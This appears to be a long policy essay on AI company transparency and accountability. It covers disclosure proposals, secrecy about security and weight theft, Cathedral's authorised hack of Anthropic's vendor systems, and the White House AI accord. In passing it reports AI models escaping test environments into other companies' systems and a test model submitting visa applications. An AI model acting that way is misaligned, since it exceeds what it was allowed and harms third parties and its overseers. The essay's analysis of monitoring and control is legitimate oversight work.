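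The Stanford researchers' findings give some reason to doubt that customers reward openness. The researchers attribute the large differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. If companies lost many sales because of secrecy, more of them would probably have given it up.

Legislators have more reason to read what developers publish, because they must decide whether to regulate. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told senators that policymakers need "reliable, factual information" about what people have actually observed from AI systems. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, noted that AI companies, which legislators might regulate, have been the main source of details about the technology and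 its risks.

Publication can also turn one company's practice into a standard. This happened with safety frameworks, and it would have been much harder if Anthropic had kept the first one private. But other companies can copy a document's format more easily than the work behind it, so someone still has to read what they publish.

### What Anthropic would have companies publish

Anthropic has asked governments to make some of these disclosures compulsory. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed rules for only the largest developers, suggesting thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Each would publish:

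- a safety framework covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and harm from misaligned AI acting autonomously;
- a statement certifying that it complies with the framework;
- a system card for each model at release.

Companies could redact sensitive passages, but lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic argued that such a law would standardise good practices "without setting them in stone" and stop companies from withdrawing voluntary disclosures as models grew more powerful. It gave similar reasons in December 2025 for endorsing California's SB 53. It wrote that developers should be transparent about how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and praised the law for leaving them flexibility in their safety measures.

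The ban on false statements works even if hardly anyone reads the framework. An employee who knows that the company is breaking its framework could report a violation of the law and claim existing whistleblower protections. For the rest of the proposal, Anthropic relied on researchers, governments and the public to read what companies published and tell responsible practices from irresponsible ones.

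The proposal would also have spared developers stricter rules, which a company can want to avoid even if it sincerely believes in transparency. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods become outdated within months. Axios (2025) described transparency requirements as a "light-touch way to approach policy" and noted that the Trump administration was not interested in strict rules.

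By June 2026 Anthropic no longer thought transparency was enough. Its *Advanced AI Framework* adds independent evaluators, civil penalties, and a risk report at least every six months. Under the framework's standard for these reports, a reader with only public information should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach "a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone with access to everything the developer knows. An ordinary reader cannot tell whether a report meets this standard, so Anthropic wants an evaluator to read the unredacted version and publish a review that covers, among other things, whether the redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered.

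Anthropic would have developers describe their security publicly only "at a general level" and give the details to a government agency on request. Developers would also report serious safety incidents to the agency within 15 days, and those reports would be exempt from public records laws.

### The limits of evidence transparency

Cotra accepts that perfect evidence transparency is impossible, because evaluators have limited time and companies will redact intellectual property. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it described its methods but did not publish its code or the instructions it gave to AI models. Cotra still considers the investigation fairly successful, and she told careful readers of the report that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine".

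Her July essay considered a much more radical plan from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Under an arms control agreement between the United States and China, almost everything an AI researcher could see would be public, except model weights, customer data and a few other things. Cotra likes the idea because researchers at competing companies, who have the expertise and a strong motive, could spot a breach of the rules and object at once. But she concedes that governments would have to force companies to give up enormously valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditing.

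Six weeks after Cotra's September essay, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how limited such a system can be. METR had used internal data and interviews with staff to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

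Brinsa also described a gap between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but it added that a factor above two seemed plausible. The two versions are consistent, but a reader of the public one would have been more confident than Anthropic was, and it is doubtful that this meets the standard Anthropic had proposed two months earlier. Publishing the uncertainty would have taught competitors almost nothing.

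The redactions in METR's assessment are harder to dismiss. Evidence about how AI speeds up research is evidence of risk, but it may also show rivals how to go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made this argument while admitting that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Cotra wants companies to learn from one another's publications, which is what Anthropic wanted to prevent in this case. The conflict is much less severe for a safeguard such as the monitor, because a rival that copies it becomes safer without necessarily becoming faster.

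Outsiders still learned something from the redacted assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have seen a single jump in ability and no lasting change of pace. He thought METR's data on unreleased models ruled out that reading. METR also showed how uncertain its figures were by publishing alternative analyses. Its main estimate from benchmark scores was that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, though he accepted them if they were necessary to get the report at all. He suggested that Congress subpoena the rest.

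## The case for keeping security details private

Developers who keep their defences private are usually more worried about thieves than about rivals learning how to go faster, which was the concern Anthropic gave for redacting METR's assessment. Somebody who wants to steal a model's weights must find out where the company stores them, who can access them and what would set off an alarm. That takes time, and the thief may get caught while searching the company's systems. A published description of the defences would reduce both the work and the risk.

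The filters and monitoring that stop customers from misusing a model raise a similar problem, because people can study them to get past them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that inside information about the company's safeguards helped government testers find weaknesses faster, and it would presumably help hostile users just as much. Anthropic also invites other outsiders to test these safeguards for rewards, but its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement first.

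Companies also have trade secrets to protect. A detailed account of how a developer secures its computing clusters could show a competitor how it builds and runs them. Peter Swire, an American law professor who has written several papers on when disclosure helps security, describes the effects of disclosure on security and on an organisation's competitive position as "largely independent" in an abstract quoted in Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure, Redux*. The rules that trigger an alarm about a dishonest employee would be very useful to a thief but nearly worthless to a rival, while the reverse may be true of a training method. So when a company redacts a passage for "security and commercial reasons", readers should want to know which reason applies.

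Candid statements also create legal risks. An admission of weakness or published advice to a board can help someone who later sues, and a company that exaggerates its defences may mislead its customers or investors. Its lawyers will prefer a sentence too vague to be damaging or false, such as OpenAI's reference in 2025 to "significant investments" in protecting its weights. For the public, this is the weakest of the four reasons, because it mainly protects the company.

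### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security specialists have argued about secrecy since long before AI. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher must not depend on being kept secret, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The modern version, *Kerckhoffs's principle*, is that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key.

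Kerckhoffs had practical reasons. Armies lose equipment, and people who know how a system works sometimes change sides. An army can replace a key quickly, but it may need months to replace a whole system of ciphers. If the system is safe only while nobody understands it, one leak ruins it. When virologists were debating whether to publish dangerous research, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier similarly told them that "security based on secrecy is inherently fragile".

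Internet encryption is the standard example. The inventors of the RSA method published it, and other mathematicians then spent years trying to break it, which gave users a reason to trust it. Users keep only their private keys secret. Swire (2001) points out in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* that an attacker who finds one person's key still cannot read messages sent to anyone else.

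Kerckhoffs's principle is about the design of defences and doesn't require anyone to publish them, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. An AI developer can build defences that would hold even if a full description leaked, and still keep the description private as an extra obstacle for attackers. But if the developer insists that a leak would be disastrous, outsiders may reasonably suspect that it relies too much on secrecy.

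### When secrecy helps

Swire wanted to reconcile two slogans that experts repeat with equal confidence. Computer scientists hold that there is "no security through obscurity", while soldiers learn that "loose lips sink ships". In Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, he announced a model meant to explain when each is right. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises it. For any piece of information, Swire asks how much its disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, which gives four cases:

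| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | *Public domain*: disclosure makes little difference to security | *Open source*: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | *Military*: keep secret | *Information sharing*: tell the defenders who need it, and try to keep it from attackers |

How much disclosure helps attackers depends largely on whether they could find out the information themselves. Swire's example in the 2001 draft is a pit covered with leaves, which may well catch the first trespasser. But if that person survives, or has friends watching, the next trespasser will walk round it. Hiding the pit therefore works best when attackers get only one try, learn little from it, and cannot tell others what they learned.

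Much of computer security meets none of the three conditions. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which are traps that make the program freeze permanently. A hacker with one copy who picks at random has an eleven in twelve chance of ruining it. A hacker with a dozen copies can try every way in, then post the answer online. Attacks also take little effort to repeat. When Swire wrote, the American military was already reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers, and a trick that stops ten attacks will not keep working against that many.

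Swire makes an exception for surveillance. Attackers discover a hidden pit when one of them falls in, but a burglar can pass a hidden camera many times without noticing it. Software that watches for intruders can stay secret for the same reason. Defenders can also make other secrets last longer by changing their defences between attacks, because what attackers learned earlier may then be wrong.

Publishing security details can show defenders weaknesses they can repair and let outside experts suggest improvements. Swire adds that openness can make a system's owner more accountable, for instance by letting others verify that the owner obeys the law. This last benefit is separate from stopping attacks, so an owner who thinks only about attacks will overlook it.

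The model uses only "high" and "low" ratings, and people can disagree about them. In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the security engineer Adam Shostack argued that estimating how much attackers learn is harder than Swire had allowed, and that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions. Replying under the post, Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard and named surveillance as the one clear case for secrecy. He also accepted that there is less reason to withhold information if attackers can manage with part of it and work out the rest. AI companies risk underestimating what attackers learn, because they make these estimates about their own defences and have a strong incentive to think their secrets are well kept.

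### Stolen weights

Swire was writing about firewalls, packaged software and encryption, where the argument for openness assumes that disclosure helps attackers little, improves defences, and spreads those defences to others who need them. Each of these assumptions is less likely to hold for model weights.

A company cannot undo the theft of its model weights, because the thief keeps a working copy. By contrast, companies can usually fix software flaws, and users can change leaked passwords. A company guarding weights therefore cares above all about the first successful break-in, rather than the number of break-ins per year that concerns an ordinary company.

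Keeping defences secret can delay a theft, possibly for a long time, but a persistent attacker will probably get in eventually unless the company uses that time to strengthen them. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to steal the weights has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. If a published description of the defences doubled the chance per attempt to 2%, the figure would be about 87%. After 500 attempts, it would be above 99% in both cases.

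*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a study of software vulnerabilities, found that full disclosure made attacks happen earlier in the life of each vulnerability but did not change their total volume. Software companies can sometimes accept earlier attacks if disclosure also speeds up the repair. But a faster repair may not help an AI developer whose model weights have already been stolen.

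People who learn of a weakness also may not repair it. Anthropic uses its models to search other people's open-source software for flaws and reports them privately to the maintainers, publishing details only after a waiting period. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew that 629 of the flaws, about one in eight, had been repaired (Anthropic, 2026). Volunteers maintain many of these projects, so a rich AI company should repair a larger share of its own flaws, but disclosure alone won't fix them.

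The third assumption, that publication spreads good defences, matters most when a product has too many users to reach privately. Only a few companies hold the most dangerous weights, few enough to talk to one another directly. Much of their security knowledge therefore fits Swire's "information sharing" case, in which they should share it with one another and keep it from everyone else. But Cotra reports that competitors find private sharing hard to arrange.

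These arguments favour secrecy, but secrecy helps least against the attackers that developers fear most. Swire advised anyone facing a determined wartime enemy to assume that the enemy already knows about any flaw the defender has found. A leading state may be able to recruit an employee who has the network plan on a laptop.

AI is also reducing the protection that secrecy gave against less skilled attackers. Security specialists told Swire in 2001 that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers followed a script somebody else had written and didn't know what to do if a step failed. An AI agent can often work out what went wrong and try again with little effort. If everyone can make repeated attempts this easily, attackers will learn to avoid more of a developer's defences.

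### What to publish and what to withhold

A blanket rule would be a mistake, because security information covers everything from the existence of a security programme to its administrators' passwords. The ratings in the table apply Swire's reasoning to eight kinds of fact. They are judgements, and a security team might reasonably change one or two.

| Fact | What to do with it | Why |
|---|---|---|
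| Whether the company has an insider-threat programme | Publish | Any competent thief will assume that it has one, and a dishonest employee may be deterred |
| The target security level, meaning the kind of attacker the defences should stop | Publish | Readers can compare it with the danger of the model, and it gives a thief no directions |
| The encryption method that protects stored weights | Publish the method, show the keys to nobody | A sound method stays secure when attackers know it |
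| How many people can copy the weights | Publish a rough number, show an auditor the list | The number can show progress, while the names would identify people to bribe or threaten |
| The result of an outside audit | Publish the auditor's name, the scope, the date and the overall verdict; give a regulator the full findings | The public learns whether anyone has checked, without a list of unrepaired weaknesses |
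| The network layout | Show it to an auditor on the company's premises | An intruder would otherwise have to explore and risk discovery |
| Detection rules | Withhold, but let an auditor test whether they work | Intruders learn little about hidden monitoring from failed attempts |
| Past break-ins | Publish after the repair | Other companies can avoid the same mistake |

Publishing only a target security level would mislead people if the company had not reached it. A developer might, for example, announce that its defences should withstand a leading state while privately believing that they would not. Admitting the shortfall might encourage some attackers, but they would still have to find the weak point, and a leading state would probably try anyway. The public has a strong interest in knowing that a company is training a model it cannot yet protect, so the company should publish whether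 it has met the target and disclose the specific gaps only to the auditor.

Detection rules are the clearest case for secrecy, and even an auditor may not need a copy. The auditor can run harmless simulated intrusions and count how many the company detects. The company could publish the result after improving the system, so that a low detection rate does not encourage attackers.

Reporting a break-in immediately would also show attackers which of their attempts the company had noticed. The security blog Shostack + Friends (2013) carried a proposal that defenders keep a random 20 to 50% of detected attacks secret and publish the rest after a random delay, once they have cleaned up. Attackers would then know that their methods might become public, but could not infer from silence that they had gone unnoticed. An AI company would need to make an exception for successful thefts of weights and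 always disclose them, because governments and other developers would have to prepare for the stolen model.

### Information that costs nothing to publish

Developers can publish the facts in the first three rows of the table at almost no risk, but many have not. Wang and colleagues accept that security worries may explain why companies say little about how they protect weights and detect insider threats. But they think companies can probably reveal more "without any tradeoff with their financial, reputational, or security interests".

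The best evidence that companies can safely disclose their general security measures is that some already do. OpenAI's public list of its defences, for example, includes staff screening. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored had published nothing that earned a point for the security of model weights. Some of those companies develop few models of their own, so they may have had little to report. A company with valuable weights has less excuse. If it thinks even confirming that it screens staff is too dangerous, it should explain why OpenAI can do so.

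A defender of secrecy could answer that each published fact makes it easier to demand the next, and that several harmless facts may together reveal something harmful. The second concern is real, since a rough headcount, an office address and a list of job titles might together identify the few people who can copy the weights, though none would do so alone. That is a reason to have someone review all the disclosures together before publication, but it doesn't justify withholding all of them.

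### Tiered disclosure and trust

The obvious compromise for the facts in the middle of the table is tiered disclosure, in which developers publish a summary and give the details to an auditor or regulator. The Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposals to governments both include a version of this.

If a company shares security details confidentially with regulators or auditors, it can no longer hide a weakness from everyone by calling it sensitive, and it can be franker with a regulator that keeps its answers confidential. But the public has to trust whoever sees the details. An auditor may be careless, lack the necessary skill, or go easy on the company in the hope of being hired again.

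Confidential reporting can also protect a company that should be under pressure. In 2001 Congress was considering a bill that would have exempted reports about computer security risks from the freedom of information law, to encourage companies to share them. Swire saw the benefit but doubted that the bill would give suppliers of weak security enough incentive to improve. Anthropic's proposal to exempt AI incident reports from public records laws carries the same risk. If a regulator receives a damaging report and does nothing, the company avoids the public embarrassment that might have forced it to fix the problem.

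The inner tier may exclude people who need to be in it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing let selected partners use its Mythos model to find flaws in software. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, regulators had privately pressed for wider sharing because the programme excluded most financial supervisors. Anthropic later loosened the rules. But widening a tier also adds risk, because each new reader could leak the information or have their computer hacked. This is a good reason to let auditors inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises without taking copies.

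Companies can reduce how much they ask the public to take on trust. The published summary could name the auditor, list the auditor's questions, and identify any the company refused to answer. The auditor could state whether the withheld material would make a reader more or less worried. Two auditors, chosen by different people, could examine the same defences. If both were satisfied, the public would have a much better reason to believe them than to believe a single auditor picked by the company, though it would still be relying on the auditors' word.

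### How Cathedral tested Anthropic

Outsiders can also learn about a company's security by trying to break in with permission. Anthropic invites this through a programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, which it says "helps us continuously improve our security". In October 2026 the startup Cathedral used the programme in a way that Anthropic did not entirely welcome.

Cathedral, a company founded to sell AI security tools, reported that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in less than half a day (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had started the company a few months earlier. The agents got in through ordinary software that Anthropic had bought from other companies for tasks such as sales and human resources.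 According to Cathedral's draft report, the data they reached included salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. But it told The Washington Post that Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). This is compatible with Cathedral's claim that the hack took hours if Cathedral counted only the time spent on the successful route. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had shut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the flaws.

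The fullest account of the dispute is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Post's. The systems Cathedral said it had breached held contact details for some customers and partners and basic records of user accounts. Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the code of Anthropic's AI systems or any model weights. Anthropic informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

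The two companies disagree about what the test meant and how Cathedral behaved. Cathedral saw a serious mismatch between what attackers can now do and the defences around some of America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not accurately disclosed everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral answered that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

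凤凰网 does not report which rule Anthropic meant. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that other companies own or run, which would prevent some tests of suppliers' software, but the reward programme has its own rules. If those rules also exclude suppliers, they leave a gap, because a real intruder could still attack suppliers' software. Anthropic may have no right to authorise attacks on another company's product, but it could require suppliers to permit testing when it signs contracts with them.

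Both sides had money at stake. Cathedral was selling protection against this kind of attack, three federal agencies had recently hired it, and investors valued it at $1.4 billion. Anthropic was less than four weeks from going public. The most useful opinion therefore came from Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, who read Cathedral's report at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem, and that although every company struggles with the risks of suppliers' software, Anthropic could have managed them better.

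The test gave readers of Anthropic's published documents information they could not have learned from a general description of how the company protects its weights. It covered a different part of the company, where staff discuss the models and an intruder might pick up useful information. Readers also got a rough idea of how well Anthropic's monitoring worked, since it caught "some" of the activity. They learned very little about how secure the weights are, because Cathedral did not reach the weights, and it is unclear whether it tried.

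The episode also supports some secrecy. Anthropic's monitoring would probably have caught less if Cathedral had known what the monitoring looked for. After telling the suppliers about the flaws, Cathedral declined to name the suppliers publicly, for security reasons. The firm Alt Security made a similar choice the following month. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the firm found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. The firm did not break into Anthropic. It publicly identified five flaws, all now fixed, and privately reported dozens more, many of which were still unfixed. Publicity may have sped up the five fixes, or the firm may have waited for them before going public.

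## The view that disclosure is not accountability

People who warn against mistaking disclosure for accountability point out that a developer could publish everything Cotra asks for, let two auditors inspect the rest, and then ignore whatever they found. Most of them accept publication itself but object when readers, especially legislators, take a published document as a sign that somebody is already dealing with the problem.

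### Four questions to ask

Political scientists worked on this distinction before anyone applied it to AI companies. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) defined accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor, such as a minister or a company, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a parliament or a court, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face formal consequences or informal ones, such as bad publicity. Bovens thought transparency helped but was not enough, because publishing information does not ensure that any particular forum will examine it. When a company posts a report on its website, no one in particular is responsible for responding.

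Jonathan Fox (2007), in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*, questioned the common assumption that transparency leads to accountability. He distinguished "clear" transparency, which shows how an institution really behaves, from "opaque" transparency, which releases information without showing this. He also distinguished "soft" accountability, in which an institution has to answer for its conduct, from "hard" accountability, in which it can also be punished. Clear transparency can help produce soft accountability, but hard accountability needs someone with the power to punish. Fox observed that transparency works through shame, so it may have little effect on those who feel none.

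Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford added a problem specific to computer systems in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). People can look inside a system and still not understand it, because its behaviour may depend on large amounts of data, the people who use it, and recent changes by its owner. A company can also release so much material that the important parts are hard to find. Ananny and Crawford recommended examining the people and institutions around the software as well as the software itself. Someone with all of a model's weights would still not know who in the company could stop its release.

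Together, these works suggest four questions about any arrangement that is supposed to hold a developer accountable:

1. **Who may ask?** Someone outside the company's management must be able to demand an explanation, and not merely request one.
2. **What may they see?** They need enough evidence to tell whether the explanation is true.
3. **Who judges?** The judge needs a standard to apply and should not depend on the company.
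4. **What follows?** A bad judgement must cost the company something that it cannot simply decline to pay.

A restaurant inspection easily passes all four questions. Inspectors can enter the kitchen, look in the fridges, compare what they find with a hygiene code and close the restaurant. A restaurant that tapes its own cleaning policy to the window has disclosed something, but it fails all four questions even if the policy is excellent.

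### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it by its other name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company leaders who signed were chief executives Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk.

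xAI, Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX, as Rugaber and colleagues explain, so news reports that name different companies as the one he signed for do not conflict. Mascellino names xAI, while The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) lists SpaceX. The White House named SpaceX when it met the signatories in December.

The text takes up one page, with the signatures on another. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of it. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

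- internal controls that monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
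- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

None of the four layers involves publishing anything, so a company could carry out all of them in full without the public learning what its auditor found. The accord promises a good deal of checking but almost no disclosure, which is the reverse of the usual fault in transparency pledges.

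Within each company, the accord does fairly well on the four questions. The board committee can ask managers for an explanation, read the auditors' reports, judge the managers' work and insist on corrections. How useful these powers are depends on how independent the directors are. At Meta, chief executive Zuckerberg has long controlled most of the shareholders' votes, so the committee members who supervise management owe their seats to him. OpenAI's committee can now rely on agreements with two attorneys general, but the accord gives the other companies' committees no comparable support.

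The signatories named nobody outside their companies to whom they must answer. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers. He also gave a reason for letting the companies police themselves: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." Ananny and Crawford would agree that it is hard, but they concluded that if outsiders can't learn much by looking into a model, that is a reason to look harder at the company that runs it.

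Trump told reporters at the signing that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Five days later he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it. The task force is the closest thing the accord has to an outside forum.

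The task force has at least started asking. Its first action followed an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the task force's vice-chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A separate working group will deal with the accord.

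It does less well on the other three questions. An early-warning system shows the government only what companies choose to report, unless somebody can also inspect their records. The judges belong to an administration that signed the accord itself and wants the industry to grow quickly. The warning included no penalty, and the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. The task force has 120 days from that meeting, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability", so the answers may change.

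### The December deadlines

The September accord had no dates, but the task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on some. The table follows the White House's statement, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The last column is a judgement about what the public could notice.

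| Deadline | Commitment | Could outsiders tell if a company missed it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Hardly, since most of the companies already employ people who could be called such a team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if companies name their auditors, which the commitment does not require |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes, because there would be no announcement |
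| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | No, because a company that aimed and failed would have kept its word |

The dates are an improvement. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's conclusion that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". A journalist can now call each company on 1 January and ask who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be newsworthy.

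But the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, give the auditor two years and still meet the deadline. The dates are also in an odd order, because the auditors may start work a month before there are any minimum standards to compare the controls with. The board committees are to review compliance by the end of January, when an auditor hired at the deadline will have been at the company for only a month. Most committees will probably be reviewing plans, because there will be few results.

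### The critics' case

Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Suppose a company hires an auditor to check only whether its monitoring software was switched on, and the auditor finds that it was. The company then has a clean independent audit, even though nobody has checked whether the software would detect a model breaking into somebody else's computers. The auditor would need the company's permission to check that, because the company wrote the contract.

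Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks pledges of this kind cannot work. In remarks to NPR that Duball quotes, he said the only way to reduce the harms of AI was "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" that lead developers to make unsafe decisions. The argument is that a developer that delays a model to make it safer bears the cost of the delay and may lose customers to rivals, while much of the damage from releasing it too early falls on the public. A pledge does not change these incentives, whereas liability would make the company pay for more of the damage and regulation would hold its rivals to the same delay.

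This argument is strong for deliberate risk-taking but weaker for mistakes. Three of the signatories had disclosed incidents in which models got out of test environments and into other people's systems, and no company gains anything by that. An auditor who spots a badly isolated test environment may get it fixed the same day, because the company wants it fixed too. So Pascal's "only way" is too strong, although an auditor's advice will carry much less weight when following it means losing a month to a competitor. Liability is also limited, because courts act after the harm and no company could pay for a true catastrophe.

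Other critics think the accord may do harm by taking the place of action. *Trump Just Pledged to Let AI Companies Do Whatever They Want* (Aronoff, 2026) accuses Trump and the executives of sharing a "sense of total impunity". A milder criticism is that a signing ceremony relieves the pressure on politicians to do something harder. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and Congress is deadlocked. The signing took place five weeks before the midterm elections, when voters were worried about AI, and everyone at the White House could cite it as evidence of action. Companies can also sign one pledge after another. Soon after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia agreed to the December deadlines, LaCasse reported that they had also signed the Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation drafted after a meeting hosted by King Charles.

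It is hard to show that the accord has displaced legislation. Trump opposed legislation before he signed the accord, so the deadlock might have lasted anyway. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, and Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. The charge would be much more convincing if opponents of a particular bill cited the accord as a reason to vote it down. If Congress instead copied the four layers into a statute, the critics would have been wrong about displacement, even if they were right that the accord was unenforceable.

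### Whether reputation can enforce a promise

Defenders of voluntary promises reply that publicity puts pressure on companies to keep them, even without a law. This only works if someone notices a broken promise and tells people who can withhold something the company needs. Staff, customers, journalists and investors can all help, though not equally.

Staff probably have the most power. Skilled researchers are scarce and rivals are eager to hire them, so a company that disgusts its researchers may lose them. Staff also know what happens inside the company. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy after a public row in 2024 over its non-disclosure agreements, and the row very likely contributed to that decision. The remedy was also easy, since a company can rewrite a policy without delaying a product.

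The Hugging Face attack is a less encouraging case. According to Duball's summary of a New York Times report, OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the attack, and the company ignored them. The newspaper had seen company emails. Journalists told the public only after models had broken into another company, so publicity about a broken promise can come after the harm.

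Customers have less power to hold developers to account. The Stanford researchers' scores gave little sign that buyers reward openness, and a business that has built its software around one company's model will not switch because an audit was late. If all six signatories missed the same deadline, a customer who wanted to punish them would have few other developers to buy from.

Investors pay attention, but not always to the same things as safety advocates. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, describes how markets around the world dipped in September after four leading companies endorsed a possible pause in AI development, because investors worried about how slower AI would affect economic growth. A chief executive watching share prices that Monday would have learned that caution can lower them. Investors do get some candour from companies. Anthropic warned in its prospectus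 that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that its systems' ability to act on their own could increase the potential for harm. But American law requires companies to describe such risks when they sell shares to the public, so reputation only partly explains this candour.

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise when keeping it costs less than the expected loss from breaking it, which is the loss if the public finds out multiplied by the chance that it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a promised safety test would delay a model at a cost of $50 million, and that being caught skipping it would cost $200 million in lost staff, sales and investment. If the chance of being caught is 20%, the expected loss is $40 million and the company skips the test. If an outside evaluator raises the chance to 50%, the expected loss is $100 million and the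 company runs the test.

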